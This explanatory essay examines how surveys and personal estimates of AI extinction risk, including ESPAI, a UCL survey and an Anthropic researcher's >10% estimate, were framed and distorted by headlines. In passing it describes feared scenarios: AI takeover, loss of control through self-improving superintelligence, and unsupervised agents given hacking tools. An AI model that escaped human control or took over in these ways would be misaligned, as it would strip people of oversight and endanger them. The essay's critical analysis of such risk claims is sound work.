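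The second reason depends on how rough the guesses are. Hinton defended his figure by saying nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The comparison would work just as well at 5 or 20 percent, so an error of that size wouldn't matter. But it would fail at 1 in 30 million, because people accept risks that small whenever they travel. A decision-maker can use a guess that is wrong by a factor of two or even ten, but not one that might be wrong by a factor of a million.

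Grace and Dietterich agree more on this than their dispute suggests. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and she writes that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers. Dietterich also wants careful analysis, but he wants it to replace the survey's guesses.

However, more analysis may not produce an agreed number. The tournament made a serious attempt, offering money for persuasive arguments and generating more than five million words of reasoning and discussion, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. After four months, few people had changed their minds, and the AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

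Short-term results have not shown whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts' accuracy on these questions had no meaningful relationship with their estimates of long-term risk.

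Journalists can publish the guesses and make clear that they are guesses. Scribner, for instance, reports Hinton's 10 to 20 percent but also includes his remark about wild guesses, and tells readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Headlines can use the verb "guess" too. "Half of surveyed AI researchers guess the risk is 5 percent or more" is hardly longer than the headlines of January 2024.

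## The claim that only 3 percent of researchers worry about extinction

Retellings can also make researchers sound less worried than they are. In 2025 and 2026, a claim spread that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry about human extinction. The figure comes from a University College London (UCL) survey that asked people for their single biggest worry about AI, so it leaves out everyone who worries about extinction but worries more about something else. It therefore need not contradict ESPAI, where 38 to 51 percent of respondents gave an outcome like extinction at least a 10 percent chance.

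### What the UCL survey asked

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the survey, which ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024. The analysis covers 4,260 people, 77 percent of whom worked at universities or research organisations.

The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 respondents answered. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found the results unhelpful, and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team then reduced them to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

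The table shows the four most frequent categories and those closest to extinction.

| Category | Share of answers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | 394 |
| Misuse | 9.9% | 368 |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 327 |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | 264 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | 149 |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 126 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | 74 |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% | 59 |
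| Disempowerment | 1.0% | 37 |

Existential risk ranked 16th, but the answers were split among 51 categories, so even the most frequent worry got only about a tenth of them. The ranking also depends on how the team defined the categories. The last five rows add up to 12 percent, more than the share for malicious use, although the true total is lower if some answers fell into several of these categories. The five categories also don't all belong together. One example under alignment and control is about people making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not serve their interests, which needn't end in extinction.

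Anyone who merges categories on one side should also merge them on the other. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Some of these may have been about very large disasters, since a respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have been counted under malicious use. The closest match to ESPAI's "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is existential risk and disempowerment combined, which total at most 4.4 percent, and no reasonable regrouping brings the figure near 38 percent.

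### From "most worried" to "worried"

O'Donovan and colleagues themselves describe the result in several ways. Their results section accurately reports that 3 percent were "most worried about existential risk". The abstract says "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks", which sounds like an opinion about where money and attention should go.

They drop "most" when they compare researchers who think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable with those who don't. They write that the first group is more likely "to worry about existential risk/alignment", 5 percent compared with 1 percent. Taken literally, this would mean that 95 percent of researchers who think AGI is inevitable don't worry about either.

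Karanam, a member of the team, had already put a stronger version of the claim in the headline of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which answers the question with "Our survey suggests not". Her text is more careful. She writes that 3 percent were "most worried" about extinction, but that this figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. She also thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a Silicon Valley niche into the mainstream of the field.

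Nature covered the survey on April 21, 2026, in an article by Elizabeth Gibney headlined "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?" The survey can't show whether the warnings are realistic, because the number of people who name a risk first doesn't measure how likely the risk is, or how likely those people think it is.

The details of the Nature article come from *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, a version that the website Intelligibberish published later that month. The line under the headline, that almost nobody "ranks existential risk as their top concern", is correct. But the Intelligibberish article later states as fact that "most researchers aren't worried about existential risk", which the survey didn't measure. It also calls the respondents "the people actually building the systems", although most worked outside industry and the sample included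 social scientists who study AI.

Further down, Intelligibberish explains what is wrong with its own headline, pointing out that a researcher can find catastrophic risk worth studying and still rank it well below misinformation. It also cites another survey, in which 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

The headline "Only 3% of AI researchers name extinction as their biggest worry" would be accurate and hardly longer. An article from 2026 should also mention that the answers are from 2024, because opinion may have changed since then.

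### How both results can be true

Suppose someone asks 100 researchers both questions, and they answer like this:

| Number of researchers | Chance they give extinction | Biggest worry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |
| 42 | 10% | Misinformation |
| 55 | 1% | Jobs |

Forty-five of the 100 researchers give extinction at least a 10 percent chance, and three name it as their biggest worry. These answers are consistent, and one newspaper could accurately report that nearly half of researchers see a serious risk of extinction while another accurately reports that only 3 percent are most worried about it.

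ESPAI's data show that many researchers are concerned about both misinformation and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Since 38 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, the two groups must share at least about 24 percent of respondents (86 + 38 − 100). If the UCL survey had asked these people for one worry, many might well have written "misinformation".

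The combination is still a little surprising. A 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people means an expected 800 million deaths, and it is hard to see how misinformation could do comparable harm. If the two samples had the same opinions, more than nine in ten of the researchers who gave at least 10 percent would have named another worry first. Perhaps many of them don't quite believe their own numbers, which would fit the other signs that the percentages are rough guesses.

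But people don't rank their worries by expected deaths. Everyone will die one day, yet few would name death if asked what worries them most. A researcher may worry more about something that is already happening, or that their own work could make worse. The UCL result is therefore only weak evidence that ESPAI's percentages are too high. It is much better evidence that most AI researchers don't think of extinction first. Someone who had heard only the "half of AI researchers" slogan might have assumed they do.

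### What each kind of question hides

ESPAI's extinction questions are closed, meaning the survey describes an outcome and the respondent only supplies a number. Nearly everyone therefore gives an answer, including people who had never considered the matter and might not have raised it themselves. Naming the outcome can also suggest to respondents that it should be taken seriously.

Besides the wording, O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI treating AI researchers as people with privileged knowledge of the future. They think it would be better to ask researchers to reflect on their own field. They cite sociological research which predicts that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. In their view, asking for probabilities sheds "very little light on diversity or uncertainty" and leaves no room to describe the risk in another way. They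 also mention that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

The complaint about room for other descriptions is fair, since a respondent who thinks "extinction" is the wrong way to describe AI's dangers can't express that with a percentage. The complaint about diversity and uncertainty fits the headlines better than the survey. Grace and colleagues report that 64 percent of respondents to the 2023 impact question gave both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes a nonzero chance. That uncertainty is lost only when a writer reduces the answers to "5 percent".

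The open question avoids suggesting extinction to respondents, but it captures only each person's biggest worry. It also doesn't measure how strong that worry is, so severe and mild worries about extinction count the same. Short answers can be hard to interpret, too. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that few of the people who mentioned misuse gave specifics, and she acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

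The UCL survey itself shows how much the format matters, because it also had a closed question about harm. Respondents saw a list of negative effects that AI could have on people's lives and ticked those they agreed with. Tech Brew (2025) reported the results:

| Harm | Ticked in the list | Closest category in the open question |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77% | 8.8% |
| Use of personal data without consent | 65% | 4.0% (privacy) |

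People can think AI could do some harm without worrying about it, so the question format may not explain the whole gap. But if the open answers showed that only 3 percent worry about extinction, they would also show that only 9 percent worry about misinformation, which is very hard to believe given the 77 percent.

Misinformation came first in the closed lists of both surveys, and most respondents to both were optimistic overall. In the UCL survey, 87 percent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or equal its risks.

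### Who was invited and who answered

In the October 2025 FAQ from AI Impacts, Katja Grace wrote that the UCL survey was 53 percent larger than ESPAI's 2023 round but worse in most ways that matter. Its response rate was 4 percent, compared with ESPAI's 15 percent, and it didn't appear to report any efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. Its authors hadn't been transparent about how they chose whom to survey, and they had apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed surveys.

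She was responding to the team's first report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The 2026 paper answers some of these points and cites her FAQ as an interesting response. The team collected 43,325 papers in four AI-related categories on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review. These papers had 165,226 authors. The team emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

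| | UCL, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | Random selection of authors who posted AI papers from January 2020 to February 2024 | All authors the team could reach from six leading venues in the prior year |
| Number of invitations | 99,516 | About 20,000 |
| Payment | None | $50 for many respondents |
| Began the survey | 7.6% | 15% (answered at least one question) |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
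| People in the results | 4,260 | 2,778 |

The UCL team gives its response rate as 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey, and compares this with 8 percent in a similar survey of AI scientists by Bao and colleagues. Grace got 4 percent by dividing the 4,260 people in the analysis by the number of invitations. Both calculations are correct, but ESPAI had a higher response rate by either measure, probably in part because it paid participants.

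Grace was also right about the excluded surveys. Respondents completed 5,318 surveys and the team analysed 4,260, leaving out 1,058, or 20 percent. According to the 2026 paper, the team kept only surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This is a normal rule, and there is no obvious reason it would remove people with a particular opinion about extinction.

Non-response bias is a bigger problem. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people who like answering such questions are not perfectly representative of the field. Just as an invitation from AI Impacts might appeal to people who worry about extinction, one from a department that studies science and society might appeal to people who worry about social harms. ESPAI has an advantage here because Grace's team looked up details of non-respondents and compared them with respondents.

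The UCL team also invited a broader group than ESPAI did, including scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool. "AI researcher" has no single correct definition. UCL's group is closer to everyone who works with AI, while ESPAI's is closer to the people who publish the field's leading research.

These differences can't explain much of the gap between 3 and 38 percent. Even if the people who ignored UCL's emails were twice as likely as respondents to name existential risk, the figure for everyone invited would be only about 7 percent. Most of the gap must come from the questions. A future survey could measure this by asking the same people first for their biggest worry and then for the chance of extinction.

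## Personal estimates in the news

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone made headlines in several countries within a day. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human goals. He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. This was a personal estimate rather than a survey result, so readers have no questionnaire, response rate or median to check.

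Survey organisers write the question, define the outcome and publish all the answers, including the unremarkable ones. People who volunteer an estimate choose the outcome, deadline and rounding themselves, and they make the news only if a journalist finds the number or the person striking. Suppose 100 researchers post their estimates, 90 of them below 1 percent and 10 above 20 percent. A reporter who covers only those 10 could describe each one accurately and still badly mislead readers about what researchers think.

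Named estimates have an advantage over ESPAI's anonymous answers because readers can find out what the person works on, who pays them and what else they have said.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On Tuesday, September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on the social media site X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people, and if it were self-improving, it could build better versions of itself.

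Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes much of the thread. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but race anyway, because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

In his most quoted line, which has no percentage, he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. He was describing the beliefs of a large group of people, but he didn't say how worried they were. Someone who sees a 1 percent chance can also believe that AI "could" kill everyone.

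Hubinger replied the same evening that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In his next sentence he gave his own estimate, a chance of more than 10 percent over the coming decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one.

Hubinger wrote "we" when he said that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" when he gave the figure, so he didn't claim that his colleagues shared that estimate. He also gave only a minimum, ">10%", so he might have had 11 percent or 40 percent in mind.

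In a second post, he explained that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. "I think the risk from present models is low," he wrote, citing Anthropic's latest risk report. According to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026), the company's August report also gave a low rating to the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by doing research on its own, but with less confidence than before.

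Two other Anthropic researchers supported Coxon's account. Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who said he was speaking for himself, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. He added that senior employees are generally the most concerned. Among ESPAI's 2023 respondents, seniority made little difference, though staff at AI companies may differ from published researchers in general.

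Coxon's post had over 150 million views by September 10, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

Lichtenberg gives two explanations for the difference. One is that Americans had turned against data centres in the meantime, so more of them were ready to hear bad news about AI. The other is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more people hear it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

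### What the headlines kept

Most outlets reported Hubinger's figure as a minimum. Fox Business wrote "over 10%", as did the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面) in *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* (2026). CBS News used "more than 10%" in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, as did Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Maxwell's headline in the San Francisco news site SFist has only "10%", which presents Hubinger's lower limit as his best guess.

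CBS News left the decade out of its headline, though a 10 percent chance within ten years is a much more urgent warning than a 10 percent chance at some point in the future. Other outlets moved the deadline closer. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that three researchers had warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". That fits Coxon's warning, but Hubinger's "next decade" runs until 2036. Newsradio 600 KOGO's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), replaced both the number and the ten years with "soon".

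None of these headlines made clear that the figure was a personal view. "Anthropic researcher says" names Hubinger's employer, so a reader could mistake the number for the company's forecast. In the articles, 界面 wrote that Hubinger "personally" thinks so, and Fox Business and Maxwell quoted him. But 界面 also rendered his "we" as Anthropic, writing that the company takes the risk of extinction seriously, which sounds more official and milder than what he wrote.

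Hubinger's low estimate of the risk from present models was missing from the headlines too. The same three articles included it, and Maxwell put it in the first sentence. But Maxwell also wrote in that sentence that AI might kill all humans "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger hadn't stated.

The chance of extinction without proper safeguards is different from the overall chance. Suppose Hubinger's overall estimate is 12 percent, he sees a 40 percent chance of proper safeguards arriving in time, and he thinks extinction can happen only without them. His estimate of the chance of extinction without safeguards would then be 12 / 0.6, or 20 percent. Maxwell's readers would be applying the 12 percent figure to a situation where Hubinger puts the risk at 20 percent.

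The table compares the headlines, including that of a PBS article discussed below.

| Outlet | Chance | Time span | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | More than 10% | None | AI "could kill all humans" |
| Fox Business | Over 10% | Next decade | AI "kills all humans" |
| Tom's Hardware | More than 10% | Next 10 years | AI "could kill all humans" |
| Maxwell, in SFist | 10% | Within 10 years | AI kills "all humans" |
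| 界面 | Over 10% | Next ten years | AI "exterminates humanity" |
| Newsradio 600 KOGO | None | "Soon" | AI could "kill all humans" |
| PBS | None | None | "The dangers of AI development" |

CBS News and Tom's Hardware combined the number from Hubinger's second sentence with the "could" from his first. Taken literally, "a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans" means the chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone, which is higher than the chance that it does. Few readers will read it that way, but Fox Business avoided the problem by dropping "could". PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) put the combined sentence in quotation marks, although Hubinger never wrote it.

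Some outlets made simpler mistakes. A line under the headline of Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reads "AI could wipe out humanity in a decade", without giving a probability. Briefly's *Shut It Down* described Hubinger as a former researcher at Anthropic, apparently confusing him with Coxon. This is a serious error because much of the news value came from Hubinger still working there.

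Some outlets covered the story without leading with the number. PBS ran an Associated Press report under the headline *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), which mentions neither a percentage nor extinction. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* gave the number but explained that it was "a personal estimate, not a company forecast" and that such probabilities are not measurements. It added that many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

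An Anthropic spokesperson replied in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". The spokesperson also supported an industry-wide agreement to pace the release of powerful models, but in these remarks neither adopted nor disputed Hubinger's 10 percent estimate.

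### Unlike numbers in one list

Several outlets tried to put Hubinger's figure in context. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) compared it with the 2022 ESPAI results and called the 10 percent median for loss of control "close to the one Hubinger cited".

The two figures are further apart than they look. ESPAI's question had no deadline and also counted severe disempowerment, so someone with Hubinger's views would have to give at least his ten-year extinction figure, and probably a much higher one. A better comparison is ESPAI's question about the next hundred years, which had a median answer of 5 percent in 2023. Spread evenly, that is 0.5 percent per decade, a twentieth of Hubinger's minimum. The respondents didn't say how they would spread the risk, and they answered three years earlier, but his estimate is clearly well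 above theirs.

Other writers listed famous people's estimates, informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". As Scribner notes, people mean different things by "doom", so a list of p(doom)s combines answers to different questions.

Axios, for example, followed Hubinger's figure with three others. It reported that Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk saw a risk "as high as 20%", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

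Hinton has used his range many times, and the event it refers to varies. *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in a CBS interview in April 2025 he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI systems "will take over". Axios describes the event as "human extinction", and Lichtenberg describes it as "AI-driven catastrophe". AI could take over without killing everyone. If Hinton thought that half of all takeovers would end in extinction, his range for extinction would be 5 to 10 percent.

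At the Abundance Summit, a business conference, in March 2024, Musk spoke of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI ends humanity and said he probably agreed with Hinton. VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) reversed this, reporting that Hinton agreed with Musk. Hinton did express agreement a year later, when he described himself in the CBS interview as being "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk".

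Each man has cited the other, so their figures shouldn't count as two independent estimates. A reader who sees both in a list will probably think two people worked out similar numbers separately.

Amodei gave Axios his figure in 2025 for the chance that things go "really, really badly". That phrase is undefined and could mean extinction, but also a worldwide dictatorship or a war. Axios published a different version the same week, in which Scribner gave Amodei's estimate as a 10 to 25 percent chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

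| Person | Stated chance | Event | Time span | Where he gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | X, September 2026 |
| Hinton | 10–20% | AI takes over | None | CBS interview, April 2025 |
| Musk | 10–20% | AI ends humanity | None | Abundance Summit, March 2024 |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios, 2025 |

Only Hubinger's estimate has a time limit, which is ten years. His figure is the lowest of the four, but it may well reflect the most alarm, because it covers only that period and only the worst outcome.

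The lists also favour people with extreme or memorable views. Scribner includes Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance at 99.99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs and considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. To show that the odds depend on whom you ask, Scribner links to a list by PauseAI. That group campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, so it has little reason to seek out researchers who would say 0.1 percent.

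News stories about the odds of extinction can feature people who avoid giving numbers. In August, Fortune (2026) covered Ibrahim, a Google DeepMind executive who was cautious about giving an exact percentage. The article still discussed how likely AI is to bring about humanity's downfall, and contrasted her with Musk.

Support for a warning can also change its meaning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. The headline refers to extinction, but Christiano was describing a loss of control. He wrote, in a remark that Axios quoted, that "most people could die" if it happened, and he made the loss of control conditional on someone building superintelligence without better alignment.

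### Should he have given a number?

Several software engineers and computer scientists objected to Hubinger's post. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, who builds computing infrastructure for AI, called it "wildly irresponsible" to publish such a figure without evidence. Gold also recommended a blog post by Bryan Cantrill, another engineer, on how irresponsible it is for technologists to spread fear this way.

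Like some critics of the surveys, Gold argues that a percentage implies evidence that doesn't exist. He says it also implies expertise. When non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could at least study earlier outbreaks. Gold also points out that Hubinger finished college in 2019.

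Gold is right about how people hear the number, and most of the headlines didn't correct that impression. Hubinger's age matters less, because if no field has a record of predicting extinction, a longer career wouldn't give him one. Hinton, who has worked on AI for decades, says he is guessing too.

Gold proposes warning people without "a made-up probability". That would remove the false precision, but it wouldn't necessarily make the coverage more careful. Coxon's post had no number and was just as frightening. KOGO's headline used "soon" instead of a percentage, and Fox LA's used "could wipe out humanity in a decade". Readers of either could easily imagine a chance far above 10 percent. From a number, people can at least learn that Hubinger may consider survival more likely than extinction. The number would have been more useful if he had also explained how he arrived at it and how unsure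 he was.

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport is less angry about the number than about a company continuing with work that its own staff consider so dangerous. He describes the employees as declaring that they have no interest in stopping. Hubinger did not say this in either of his posts, and Marks blamed commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors.

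Newport then tries to work out what Hubinger was worried about. His answer is a narrow class of AI agents, which are programs that carry out a language model's suggestions. People equip the agents in this class with hacking tools and leave them unsupervised for days. Newport argues that companies could stop building them with almost no loss of revenue, and he doubts that they could become superintelligent on their own.

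This is a serious proposal about a present danger, but it's a poor reading of Hubinger. Newport quotes only Hubinger's first post. In the second, Hubinger rated the risk from present models as low and said his concern was self-improving superintelligence. Newport's article shows how quickly the discussion moved on without that clarification, even among critics who wrote at length.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) complains that the event itself is undefined. He finds "something grimly funny" about the brackets in Marks's phrase, and asks which outcomes are *similarly* bad. He also argues that if AI helped someone make a deadly virus, the virus would be the direct hazard, and disease experts would know more about it than AI researchers do. ESPAI's extinction questions have the same weakness, since they don't specify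 how AI would cause the disaster. In his two posts, Hubinger at least names an outcome and the kind of AI he fears, but not how it would kill people.

### Marketing or candour

When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was preparing its first public share sale, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people saw his post either as a terrible mistake by the company or as deliberate "fear marketing", on the theory that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth a lot of money. Critics also suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors.

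Coxon had denied in advance that his post was "a marketing stunt". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have owned any of its shares. He therefore had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, although he still owned part of OpenAI, which was planning its own share sale.

That defence doesn't apply to Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic. But saying that the company has no plan for controlling its most important future product is an odd way to attract investors. The company's spokesperson talked about safeguards instead of repeating the number, which suggests that Anthropic didn't find it helpful. The timing also counts against the marketing theory, since people in the field were giving similar warnings years before there were any shares to sell. Fear may still help the company, but that is weak evidence that Hubinger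 was insincere.

A third group of writers saw his post as unusually frank. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* wrote that he had "said out loud" what many people in AI "only whisper". Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. The Next Web thought the number was newsworthy, whether or not it was correct, because the person whose job is to solve the problem was willing to state it under his own name.

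There is good evidence that some insiders have long held such views. Besides the public statements by Hinton and Amodei, Axios reports months of conversations with dozens of people inside the two companies, who sounded "increasingly spooked". This doesn't show that most insiders would give a figure like Hubinger's. Four researchers spoke up in public, and people who disagreed had less reason to post and less chance of being quoted. Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

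Axios also pointed out that 10 percent can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" within an AI company, while hardly anyone outside the industry would accept such a risk from a plane or a drug. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The imagined warning is about future aircraft rather than the plane the passengers are on, just as the researchers' estimates are about future AI, a point the headlines left out.

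## What audiences took the percentages to mean

Gold thinks non-technical people take "10%" for an expert estimate, and Axios writes that people outside the AI labs increasingly hear the warnings "as a safety alarm". Both ideas are plausible, but neither source gives any data from readers.

Several experiments show that warnings about extinction make people somewhat more worried about AI, and polls show that many Americans are worried. None of these studies tested what people take the percentages to mean, and no other known study has. The best clues to likely misreadings come from research on weather and election forecasts.

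### Experiments with extinction warnings

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments, conducted with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants saw five headlines with their opening text, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the writing style was the same for all three topics.

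People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. That is about what you would see if one person in four moved up a point. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. Concern about immediate harms, such as misinformation and job losses, didn't consistently fall. This was Hoes and Gilardi's main question, because critics often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems.

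None of the 19 outcomes Hoes and Gilardi measured shows what a reader thinks a percentage refers to. The capability question is also hard to interpret, since respondents rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone who has just learned that AI *could* kill everyone might give a higher rating without thinking AI any more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but for existential risks they report the effect of the headlines only on capability in their article.

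Their introduction also cites ESPAI's median of 5 percent and adds that this estimate "is now referred to as" p(doom), although people use that name for anyone's estimate of the probability of almost any AI catastrophe.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of such risks, asked 500 American and Dutch participants in its first study to estimate the percentage chance that AI causes human extinction in the next century (Otto, 2023, *Paper Summary*). Participants then read or watched one of ten media items, ranging from a Washington Post opinion piece to a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie, and answered again. The average answer rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent.

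In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with 350 Americans and seven newer items. The average answer rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's piece in Time had the largest effect. CNN and a Fox News video raised the average by 8 or 9 points, but the median answers for those two items were among those that moved least. This suggests that a few people raised their answers a lot while most hardly changed theirs.

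Neither study had a control group. Participants answered the same question shortly before and after a frightening article, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Only 50 people saw each item, and the team didn't check whether the effect lasted. The researchers also counted any rise in a person's answer as an effect and any fall as no effect, so random changes would have looked like an effect. The averages don't have that problem, and they suggest that a single news item can move people's stated chances by several points. But someone whose answer rises from 10 to 20 percent may have no clearer idea of what either number means.

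The study closest to ESPAI took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after the event. Soares was therefore helping to measure his own effect on the audience.

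The main question used the wording of ESPAI's general question, plus an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". The mean answer rose from 50.5 percent before the talk to 56.9 percent after it. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, six lowered it and 54 kept it. Newcomers changed their answers most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Before the talk, newcomers had given similar estimates to everyone else. Among AI experts, by contrast, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

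ESPAI's respondents had given a median of 5 percent and, according to Kestin and Soares, a mean of 16.2 percent. People who attend an evening event about a book with that title are unusually worried, which probably explains most of the difference. The answer format may explain some of it, because ESPAI's respondents typed a number, while the Harvard audience picked one of seven ranges, with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle and "very unlikely or impossible" at the bottom. Someone with no idea could easily choose the middle range.

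Kestin and Soares replaced each range that respondents selected with its midpoint, so they counted a person who thinks the chance is one in a million as answering 2.5 percent. Their abstract gives the median after the event as "70%", the midpoint of "60–80%", though respondents could select only the range.

People who are worried by a message don't necessarily act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. The ranking fits these explanations, but it would look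 the same if people simply didn't believe the messages about existential risk.

The popular claim that half of AI researchers see a 10 percent risk appeals to the authority of experts, and other research has tested similar appeals. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about scientific consensus increased their support for beneficial uses of AI. It draws on the gateway belief model, the theory that people who learn that experts agree adjust their own beliefs and then the policies they support. The popular claim conveys much less agreement, because it describes an evenly divided field, and even the half who see the risk need not expect a catastrophe.

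### Percent of what?

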